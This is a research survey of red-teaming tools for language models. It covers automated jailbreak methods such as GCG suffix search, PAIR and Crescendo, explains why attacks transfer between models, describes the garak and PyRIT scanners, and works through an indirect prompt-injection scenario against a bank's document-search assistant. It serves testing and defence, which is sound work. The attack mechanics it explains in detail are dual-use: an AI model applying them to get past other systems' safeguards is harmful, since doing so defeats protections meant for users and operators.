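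Most studies of fairness toolkits in practice concern people who build predictive models, so they are only indirect evidence about red teams. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) used focus groups, interviews and a survey to examine whether the toolkits were fit for purpose in commercial settings. Thirunahari summarizes the research in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, listing compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) starts from evidence of a disconnect between what practitioners need and what fairness researchers offer, and describes a simulated scenario in which 20 machine-learning practitioners used toolkits to make critical decisions.

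The What-If Tool's developers, Wexler and colleagues, first intended it for journalists, activists and civil society groups. Trials showed that most of them couldn't use it because it required a trained model and a dataset, and its eventual users had some experience with machine learning. Someone red-teaming another company's product would often face the same obstacle, since they may have neither the product's data nor a record of its decisions.

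*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 people, mostly in the software industry, giving priority to those who already knew about fairness toolkits. The belief that a toolkit would help with the job was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use one (standardized coefficient 0.47), followed by habit (0.32). Habit was the strongest predictor of how often people reported using one (0.54). Ease of use and employer support had no significant effect.

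The result for habit is almost true by definition, because people who use a tool out of habit are bound to report using it often. The result for ease of use seems to contradict the complaints in the earlier research, but it may reflect the sample, since people who already know the toolkits have got past the worst of the difficulty. A survey taken at one time also can't show what would make someone start using a toolkit. Voria and colleagues recommend making the toolkits easier to use and giving people more support, which is sensible but doesn't follow from their figures. The finding about expected usefulness matters most for red teams, who have little reason to learn a toolkit that needs a lot of extra work before it can test a chatbot.

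Fairness tools may also stop being maintained. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined between 50 and 62 fairness projects on GitHub (the paper's totals differ) and found that 53% became inactive within their first three years. Projects tied to industry or other non-academic organizations were the most consistently active. This favors the better-known toolkits, but a red team that picks a small academic project for one unusual metric may have to maintain it itself.

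### How much reuse there is

There is little documented reuse of the original toolkits in red teaming. CSET's catalogue of tools, which Yee last updated in August 2025, includes AI Fairness 360 but not Fairlearn, Aequitas or the What-If Tool. Yee classes AI Fairness 360 as a general evaluation toolkit but asks whether it is only for predictive models. The entry lists tables, images, and audio or time series as its targets, does not mention language models, and lists no support for multi-turn conversations. Yee also found that the toolkit's documentation focuses more on reducing bias than on measuring it.

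The best evidence for reuse is *Red Teaming*, which lists Fairlearn and Aequitas among open-source red-teaming tools. But it gives each a single line, calling Fairlearn useful for looking up common metrics, and includes no example of a red team using either. The list came out of work on a fairness monitoring tool, so it shows little more than that developers considered the toolkits relevant.

Later tools have reused the formulas of older fairness toolkits more than their software. LangFair has its own code for classification metrics, which users can calculate as differences or ratios. Bouchard and colleagues cite AI Fairness 360 for the differences and Aequitas for the ratios. They describe the older toolkits as groundwork that doesn't suit generated text. LangFair's measures for free text come mostly from research on language, and include word overlap, sentiment and the rate at which stereotyped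 words appear near words for a group. LangFair is an evaluation package and has no component that searches for prompts that produce worse outputs, but its paired prompts could be useful to a red team that supplied its own search. *FairLangProc*, by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), presents a second package for language models, which puts recent metrics, datasets and methods of reducing bias behind one interface. It works with the widely used Hugging Face software and is aimed mainly at people who want to correct a model.

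Some bias testing reaches red teams through scanners, which run a ready-made set of attacks. LangTest is the clearest overlap between fairness toolkits and red-teaming tools. Mim and colleagues count it as a fairness project, while *Red Teaming* lists it as a tool that runs several safety evaluations with one line of code. Bouchard and colleagues group it with tools that send every model the same fixed prompts, which makes models easy to compare but may miss biases specific to an application. Bias is less prominent in the better-known scanners. Yee's examples of what Giskard tests in language models are prompt injection, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy. The entry for garak refers broadly to unintended or unsafe output, and the one for Promptfoo mentions more than 50 plug-in tests but names none for stereotypes.

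The older toolkits need almost no adaptation for language models used as classifiers. If a company uses a model to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", the output is a table of decisions, and Fairlearn or Aequitas can compare groups as they would for any other classifier. A red team could rewrite the applications to look for the changes that produce the largest gap between groups, using the toolkit to measure it. The team would still need to know each applicant's group and, for equalized odds, who deserved an interview.

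## Programs that write adversarial prompts, and how far they depend on one model, 2022–2026

LangFair and the older fairness toolkits score a model's answers to a given set of prompts, but the tester still has to find the prompts that draw out its worst behavior. From 2022 onward, researchers published programs that automate this search for language models. Some use the target model's gradients to assemble a string of tokens (words and word fragments). Others have a second language model write ordinary sentences and revise them after each reply from the target. In 2023 it seemed that a string built on one open model would also work on most others, including commercial chatbots. Later experiments have mostly contradicted this, and they partly explain why an attack that works on one model fails on another.

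### Gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the tester's request unchanged and adds a suffix to it. The suffix begins as filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and the search changes it to make the model more likely to open its answer by agreeing, for example with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues expected a model that began this way to continue with the rest of the answer. They included the restatement because a suffix could also produce a bare "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

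GCG tries to lower the loss

L = −log P(opening | request + suffix),

where P is the probability that the model produces the whole opening. In an invented case, the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming the ones before it. P is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the loss is 3.22. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.3, P becomes 0.12 and the loss falls to 2.12.

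FGSM could nudge every pixel of an image slightly. A token has no slightly different version, so GCG has to swap it for another one. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist:

1. For each position in the suffix, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss. GCG lists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all.
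2. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and makes each one in a separate copy of the suffix.
3. It runs the model on all 512 copies to measure their actual loss, because the gradient is unreliable for a change as large as a whole token.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts again, for 500 steps.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same as GCG but tried swaps at only one position in each step. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, produce 100 exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded with 57% of them and AutoPrompt with 3%. Later variants of GCG change other details. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds randomness to the choice of tokens, because a greedy search can settle on a poor suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also puts the optimized tokens in front of the request.

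GCG builds one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues began with a single request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, up to 25. The suffix they built this way on Llama 2 7B worked on 84 of 100 new requests. GCG can also search on several models at once, but it can add their gradients directly only if the models share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

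GCG's search needs white-box access to a model. A tester who can reach a shop's chatbot only through its chat window could run GCG on an open model and paste the resulting suffix into the chat, but this helps only if the suffix also works on the chatbot's model.

### Attacker models

A program that has only the chat window must learn from the target's replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, credit Perez and colleagues, who published in 2022, with pioneering the use of a second language model for automated red teaming. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, turned the idea into a simple loop called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker model receives a goal and instructions, and then:

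1. The attacker writes a prompt, with a note on how it improves on the previous one.
2. The target replies. It receives only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. A scorer decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

The attacker might first ask the shop's chatbot outright for a refund. If the chatbot replies that refunds end after 30 days, the attacker can write a next prompt that addresses that rule, whereas GCG does not use the wording of a refusal.

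Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each request and stopped each one after three rounds, so a request took at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded with 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 7B and no more than 3% on two Claude models. On Vicuna it used about 10 queries per success, compared with 256,000 for GCG. These counts aren't directly comparable, because GCG's queries are runs of a model on the tester's own computer, while PAIR's are often messages to a commercial service that charges for them.

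Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) follows several revisions of a prompt at once and drops the unpromising ones. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, TAP's reported success rate was above 80% on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but both TAP and PAIR do much worse on Llama 2 and Claude.

Crescendo spreads an attack over a conversation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models' resistance to jailbreaks, says Crescendo uses the target's own replies to escalate toward prohibited content. An attack on the shop's chatbot might begin with questions about how deliveries work and move in small steps toward one customer's address. PAIR could miss this kind of weakness because its target starts a new conversation with every prompt.

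Some methods need more access to the target model than its text output, but don't need its gradients. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe one by Andriushchenko and colleagues that randomly changes a prompt's suffix, guided by the target's token probabilities. It reached a 100% success rate on a range of models, but took up to 10,000 queries per request and needed a handwritten template for each target. Most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

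| Method | Access to the target | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Swaps tokens in a suffix |
| Adaptive random search | Token probabilities | Changes a suffix at random, within a handwritten template |
| PAIR | Text replies | Revises one prompt after each reply |
| TAP | Text replies | Revises several prompts and drops the weakest |
| Crescendo | Text replies over several turns | Builds each message on the previous reply |

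### The claim that suffixes are universal

Zou and colleagues built suffixes on two sets of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded:

| Target | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
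| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These results were surprising because nobody had run the search on any of these five models. They were also uneven, and the attacks almost always failed on Claude 2. The last column counts a request as a success if any one of four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. Longer searches could make transfer worse. Loss on the source models kept falling or leveled off, but success on the commercial models rose in the first half of the run and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to the source models.

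Many readers nevertheless took the paper to show that optimized suffixes are universal. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. Only six of them, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimization for safety, in which developers train a model on judgments about which answers are better. Meade and colleagues built three new suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, and measured how many percentage points each suffix added to a target's rate of harmful answers.

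The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B, which had no preference training. OpenChat 3.5 also had none, but suffixes sometimes failed to transfer to it.

Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the preference-trained models. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B did not reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa, although the two models come from the same developer and share a tokenizer. This is limited evidence about transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were built on. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models together, two produced no harmful answers from either.

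The suffixes from Vicuna are better evidence against universality, because GCG breaks Vicuna easily and the suffixes still didn't transfer to Llama 2 or Gemma. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours. They accept that transferable suffixes may exist, but claim that GCG does not find them reliably. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

Newer results also show uneven transfer between models. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of suffix search designed for transfer. Suffixes from Llama 3 8B succeeded with 47% of requests on Yi-1.5 9B, 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11% on GPT-4.1 mini and 10% on Llama 2 7B. Suffixes from Vicuna 13B succeeded with 48% on Yi but only 1% to 3% on the commercial models. Part of the success on Yi may be because it refuses fewer requests. Still, Llama 3's suffixes worked less often on Llama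 2 than on Yi, which comes from another developer, so a shared family name is a poor guide to transfer.

### When attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a better way to predict which jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 published jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. The models came from three families and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average of its ten scores, while its success on the target model was determined by the highest of the ten.

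They also measured how similar two models are. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes from its input. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations and compared the two models' lists. If two lists share 50 entries, they contain 150 different entries in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

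A prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed poor transfer. But attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so a tester can't conclude from low similarity that an attack will fail.

Angell and colleagues made models more alike to test whether similarity causes transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the imitator's own refusals of harmful ones, so the imitator never saw the other model's response to a harmful request. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the lists went from sharing about 44 entries in 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the original. This happened in all three pairs they tried, and also with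 suffixes they built with GCG.

This experiment supports a guess that Zou and colleagues made in 2023, that Vicuna's suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on commercial targets.

Suffixes from the same source can also differ greatly. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on four models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of their analysis therefore concerns transfer between requests on one model, and uses the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

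Suppose, for simplicity, that activations consist of two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A harmful request produces (0.9, 0.2), and the same request with a suffix produces (0.3, 0.5). The suffix pushed the activations 0.6 away from refusal and shifted the second number by 0.3. Ball and colleagues found that the push away from refusal was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. Considered alone, one extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 1B and by about 35 on Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

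They then rewarded this push during the search on Llama 3.2, which raised the share of request-suffix combinations that succeeded from 1.4% to 2.1%. That supports their explanation, but the improved suffixes still failed almost every time. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also found wide variation among 1,200 suffixes built on Gemma 2 2B, so the 2024 study's three suffixes per source are a small sample.

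*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on a model's input with attacks on its internal state. A simplified version of the argument uses two networks that compute the same function in different ways, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. For some input, the first network has the internal state (2, 1) and weights (1, 0), so its output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The second stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, with state (1, 2) and weights (0, 1), and its output is also 2. If an attacker adds (3, 0) to each internal state, the first output rises to 5 but the second stays at 2.

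Their experiments fit this argument. They fed learned vectors into language models in place of typed words, and these attacks almost never worked on another model. Text suffixes could transfer, though unpredictably. Gupta and colleagues built suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested them on 14 others. A single suffix's success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A red-teaming tool that attacks with learned vectors can therefore be useful for studying one open model, but its results are a poor guide to any other.

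### Tokenizers and chat templates

GCG chooses tokens, but the user of a hosted chatbot can only type text. The service then splits that text into tokens again, and the result may differ from what the search tested. In an invented example, the request is "Describe the key" and the search has chosen "board" and "!!" as the suffix. The tokenizer also has a single token for "keyboard":

| Stage | Tokens |
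|---|---|
| The search tests | Describe / the / key / board / !! |
| The target receives | Describe / the / keyboard / !! |

GCG measured the loss on the five-token version, which nobody can produce by typing because the tokenizer always turns "Describe the keyboard!!" into four tokens.

To filter out such candidates, attack software converts the suffix to text and back and checks that the tokens are unchanged. The check misses the problem in this example because "board!!" by itself becomes "board" and "!!", the two tokens the search selected, and the merge happens only when the request and the suffix are tokenized together. A merge can also happen where the suffix meets the chat template, the fixed text and markers that indicate which words come from the user and where the model's answer should begin.

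The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox runs the check on the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, it rejected 56.4% of the candidates, while an existing program rejected 54.7%. The average difference is small, but the stricter check removed extra candidates in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters were impossible to type.

The stricter check and other corrections, such as fixes to misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The model weights, requests and attack algorithm were the same. A tester using the uncorrected software would have thought these models safer than they were. A tester can also make a model seem less safe than it is by feeding tokens directly to it and counting a success that no user could reproduce.

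*AdversariaLLM* reports that widely used copies of open models sometimes come with a chat template that differs from the developer's, or with incorrect markers for the end of a turn. Some templates insert the current date, so the text around the same suffix can change slightly from one day to the next. The toolbox therefore saves every token it sends.

Such software details may partly explain why two groups got very different results on Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded with 56% of individual requests, while Chao and colleagues reported 2%. The groups also used different requests and scorers, so the software is unlikely to account for the whole gap, but *AdversariaLLM*'s corrections did clearly change results on this model.

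### Architecture, tokenizer and safety training

A new target model usually differs from the source model in architecture, tokenizer, template and safety training all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference stopped an attack. A few experiments come close to isolating one.

The evidence is best for safety training. Meade and colleagues trained the untuned version of Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of the chat version. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of the requests in five test sets, and the original gave none. Yet GCG broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to break. Both have the same architecture and tokenizer, so the difference must come from training. The experiment doesn't show which part of Meta's training made the original so resistant, because imitation replaced all of it.

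Du and colleagues fine-tuned three open models by training only a small set of added weights. Suffixes that had worked on the original models then failed completely on the fine-tuned versions. The team designed this training to defeat suffix searches, so an ordinary model update would probably have a smaller effect. Still, a tester who reruns stored suffixes after an update may see a success rate of zero even though a new search would succeed.

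Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen 2.5 3B more often than the reverse, and they describe the Llama model as better aligned. This result too is consistent with safety training affecting how well suffixes transfer, but the models also differ in size, design and vocabulary.

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on Vicuna transferred to models with different tokenizers, including Pythia and Falcon. A shared tokenizer does not guarantee transfer, as the two Llama 2 models show. None of these experiments changed only the tokenizer or only the template, so how much either one affects transfer is unknown. The 28% improvement in *AdversariaLLM* is for attacks on the source model, not for transfer.

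There is even less evidence about architecture, because most of these studies compared transformers that generate text one token at a time. Among the image-and-text models, Gupta and colleagues found some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built around the same language model. Sharing the image-processing component made little or no difference.

### Attacks that rely on meaning

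An attacker model's prompts consist of ordinary sentences, so they should depend less on an exact sequence of tokens. Chao and colleagues tested this by taking prompts that had worked on Vicuna and sending them to other models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded:

| New target | PAIR prompts | GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 25 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0 |
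| Claude 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 |

PAIR's prompts transferred much better to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but slightly worse to GPT-3.5. Readable prompts therefore depend less on one model, but neither kind had any real success on Llama 2 or Claude, which had the strongest safety training of the time.

PAIR also has less need for transfer, because a tester can run it again on the new target. A fresh run on GPT-4 succeeded with 48% of requests, compared with 27% for prompts transferred from Vicuna. For a red team, a program that works on many models is often more important than a single prompt that does. GCG's code also runs on many open models, but a new search requires the weights.

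Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a more elaborate attacker, REPRO, which keeps a population of prompts, combines parts of several into new ones, and chooses among known strategies based on how well each has worked so far. It uses a 7-billion-parameter attacker model and runs on a single consumer graphics card. It reached a 100% success rate on all 36 targets, with a median of 24 queries per request in the runs where they were counted.

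Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the scorer that guides the search also produces the final result, and that the search stops as soon as the scorer accepts an answer. This can inflate the 100% figure. If a scorer wrongly accepts 5% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 24 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The results are good evidence that one black-box program can run against many models without new code for each, but weaker evidence that every model gave a harmful answer to every request.

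### Reasoning models and diffusion models

REPRO's targets included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nano, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Attacker models can evidently be run against them in the same way as against older chatbots, but identical scores of 100% don't show whether the reasoning made a target harder to attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also describe OpenRT, a framework whose developers tested 37 attack methods on 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One method, which evolves attack programs, reached 100% on 18 of the 20 models.

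GCG fits reasoning models less well because its usual loss is computed for an answer that starts immediately after the prompt, whereas a reasoning model writes its reasoning first. A tester would have to choose a target opening and decide whether to place it in the reasoning or in the answer.

GCG needs a larger change to work on diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked positions and can fill them all in at once. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) found the original GCG inefficient and not applicable to such models, including LLaDA. The researchers replaced the compliant opening with target phrases at chosen positions in the answer and added up the loss for each. They also made the search work through the suffix from the first position to the last, instead of testing a random selection of swaps.

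*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) also uses a loss suited to LLaDA, based on how well the model restores masked tokens. In one experiment, the search starts from suffixes built with Qwen, a model that writes one token at a time. A new architecture can therefore require rewriting a gradient-based attack before anyone can test for transfer, whereas PAIR needs only a way to send LLaDA a prompt and read the reply.

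## Scanners and test frameworks for language models, 2023–2026

Methods like GCG and PAIR first appeared as research code. Derczynski and colleagues point out that such code often needs a lot of modification before it runs on a different target, so testers had to adapt each attack separately. Since 2023, developers have combined attacks, scorers and connections to target models in single packages. These packages follow two main designs.

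A scanner lets testers run ready-made attacks and scorers with one command, but they have to accept its developers' threat model. A framework supplies parts for building custom attacks and evaluations. It can fit almost any threat model, but testers have to provide the test data, write code and decide what counts as a failure. Microsoft's PyRIT is mainly a framework, and NVIDIA's garak is mainly a scanner, although Derczynski and colleagues called it a framework.

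One test case works in both scanners and test frameworks. A user asks a language model to summarize a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to include a false claim. The attack, an indirect prompt injection, succeeds if the summary presents the claim as true.

### The test case in garak

Derczynski and colleagues modeled garak on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analyzing the replies. In garak, a probe produces prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, such as repeating training data or recommending software packages that don't exist. A generator passes the prompts to the target, and a detector checks each answer for the weakness. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts on the way, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. Each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors, so the user only has to name the target. garak's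 *Our Features* lists scanning without supervision among the program's strengths.

For the summary attack, garak has a probe with a stock text about the Eiffel Tower. The reference documentation for garak lists its ingredients: three ways of asking for a summary, two planted instructions, four ways of setting the instruction off from the surrounding text, and five target phrases, most of them false claims about the tower. These combine in 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 ways, before any change to the paragraphs around them. A run then goes as follows:

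1. The probe joins a request for a summary, the paragraphs and a planted instruction into one prompt.
2. The generator sends the prompt to the model and collects the answers, five per prompt by default.
3. The detector searches each answer for the target phrase and records a hit if it finds one.
4. An evaluator adds up the hits and passes, and garak writes them to a report.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public archive that accepts garak results, has a record of this test. AVID (2026) reports that Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed 215 of 256 attempts, an attack success rate of 16%. In a second record, where the task was to translate a text from English into Chinese, the same model passed only 84 of 256 attempts, an attack success rate of 67%.

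garak's *Going further* rejects comparisons between probes because their scores have no common scale, so the fourfold difference in rates doesn't show that the model is four times as vulnerable when it translates. The planted instructions may be more forceful in one probe than in the other, for instance, and the rates would then differ even if the task had no effect.

Matching a phrase is a crude test of deception. The detector records a hit if the model quotes the planted sentence to warn the reader about it, and a pass if the model repeats the false claim in its own words. The choice of detector can also change the result. In a third test listed by AVID, garak checked 256 answers from rnj-1-instruct with two detectors. A classifier for toxic text marked 73 as failures, and a phrase match marked 205. The attack success rate is therefore 29% if the tester is measuring toxic language, or 80%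 if the tester is measuring whether the model produces the attacker's phrase.

### Reading garak's scores

Besides the full log, garak produces a shorter log of the successful attempts and a web page that summarizes the run. garak's *Reporting* explains several scores that its developers have added alongside the plain success rate.

One of them, hit@k, estimates how often an attacker would succeed at least once in k tries at the same prompt. If a prompt received n answers and c of them were hits, then

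hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose one of five answers was a hit. For one try the score is 1 − 4/5 = 20%, for two tries it is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and for five tries it is 100%. The tool then averages the scores over all prompts. For the shop's chatbot, hit@5 would stay at 12% if the same 12 requests always worked, and come to about 47% if every request worked 12% of the time.

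The report also gives 95% confidence intervals when there are at least 30 results. By default, garak calculates them with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and measures how much the success rate varies. If every attack fails, every sample contains only failures, so a plain bootstrap interval has zero width, like the t-interval. The attempts also aren't independent, because the Eiffel Tower prompts reuse the same few instructions and phrases, so 256 of them contain less information than 256 different attacks would.

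A further score compares the target with other models. garak's *Calibration* describes a reference set of recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider. The developers run each probe on the set and calculate the average pass rate and its standard deviation. The target's score is

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation.

Suppose the reference models pass 30% of a probe's attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the target passes 42%. Its Z-score is +1.2, which garak's developers class as much better than average, even though 58% of the attacks succeeded. The Z-score could help a company choose between several models, but the 58% success rate is the relevant figure for judging whether its chatbot is safe enough.

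Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since users can customize every run and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. Garak's Z-score, which compares a result with a reference set, is effectively a benchmark. It is a reasonable addition because a bare pass rate is hard to interpret, but their objection still applies when users change the default settings before making the comparison.

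A model can also score well because it is less capable. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* shows results for prompts that hide an instruction in an encoding. An old GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model probably couldn't decode most of the instructions, so it couldn't follow them.

### The test case in PyRIT

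Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024 for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. In its framework, the tester builds the summary attack from separate parts:

| Part | Its role in the test |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the objective, the documents and the planted instructions |
| Converter | Rewrites a planted instruction, for example by translating it |
| Target | Sends the document to the model and returns the summary |
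| Attack strategy | Decides what to send, and what to do after each answer |
| Scorer | Judges whether the summary presents the false claim as true |
| Memory | Stores the conversations, scores and results in a database |

The team can use its own documents instead of a text about the Eiffel Tower. It can also replace the phrase match with a language model that uses a written rule to distinguish summaries repeating the claim from those warning about it. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list true/false answers, rating scales and categories among the built-in scorer types, and a team can also write its own scorer.

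A single-turn strategy sends each document once, but PyRIT also includes multi-turn strategies, such as TAP and Crescendo, that adapt the attack to the target's responses. In this test, an attacker model could read the summary and, if the target had ignored the planted instruction, write a new one. In the paper that introduced PyRIT, Lopez Munoz and colleagues credit outside contributors with adding TAP and GCG.

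A PyRIT test with 20 documents, four converters and five ways of asking for a summary requires 400 conversations, and someone has to read a sample of the answers to check whether the scorer follows the rule. If a second team built the same test in PyRIT with different documents and a stricter rule, the two success rates would not be comparable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving Microsoft's red team from fully manual probing to probing supported by automation. Running many tests also helps the team estimate how likely a failure is. The team could use versions of GPT-4 without its usual restrictions to write attacks. Most users don't have access to such models, and an ordinary commercial model may refuse to write the attacks.

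Dheekonda and colleagues think testers spend too much time building such workflows. With their framework, the tester describes an objective in plain language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. They work for Dreadnode, which sells the product, so they have an interest in making older tools look laborious, but the setup work they describe is real. The tester should still check the agent's choices, such as which attacks it left out.

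### A bank's document-search assistant

The difference between the designs matters most when the target includes other software besides a model. Suppose a bank gives its employees an assistant that answers questions about internal documents. Search software finds the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A language model writes the answer, and a filter checks it before the employee sees it. The bank worries about two attackers. One is an outsider who hides an instruction in a complaint letter, knowing the bank will file it. The other is a curious employee who asks about documents that only senior managers may read.

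The bank's security team first runs garak on the bare model. The scan tests whether the model obeys instructions in a document, which is part of the first threat, but the probe puts the document directly into the prompt. In the real system, the search software must find the letter first, and the filter may stop the answer afterward. The chance of a successful attack is therefore

P(success) = P(letter found) × P(model obeys, if found) × P(filter misses it, if obeyed).

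Suppose the team plants a letter in a test copy of the system and asks 200 ordinary questions. The search finds the letter for 50 of them, the model follows the letter's instruction in 20 of those, and the filter stops five of the 20 answers. The attack therefore succeeds on 15 of the 200 questions, or 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The scan of the bare model could estimate only the 0.4, and only roughly, because the scan's text about the Eiffel Tower is unlike a complaint letter.

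The attacker can also improve the first factor without changing the model. A letter that repeats words employees often search for might turn up for 180 of the 200 questions. If the other factors stay the same, the success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 27%, but the scan's result does not change.

The scan doesn't detect the second threat. If the search software ignores permissions, an employee can ask an ordinary question and receive a passage from a confidential board paper, without any jailbreak or model error. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that garak measures how easily a tester can draw certain behavior from a language model, and that it doesn't cover problems in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls.

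The team could run garak on the whole assistant instead. NVIDIA currently describes garak as able to test anything from a bare model to a full application with guardrails and tools. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes other software that can target either a bare model or a model combined with guardrails. Testing the whole assistant would include the bank's filter and its instructions to the model. But the probe would still paste its document into the question, so the search for a planted letter would remain untested. The assistant might also refuse to discuss the Eiffel Tower because it answers only questions about the bank. The detector would record that refusal as a pass, and the report would make the assistant look resistant to an attack that was not really tested.

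A framework can test both threats, if the team provides what it needs:

| Question | What the team must supply |
|---|---|
| Does the search find a planted letter? | A test copy of the document index, and code that adds a letter and waits until the search covers it |
| Does the assistant obey the letter? | Realistic letters, employees' usual questions and a scorer with a written rule |
| Can employees read what they shouldn't? | Test accounts with different permissions, and a list of who may read which document |
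| Does the web page display a harmful link? | Code that operates the page in a browser |

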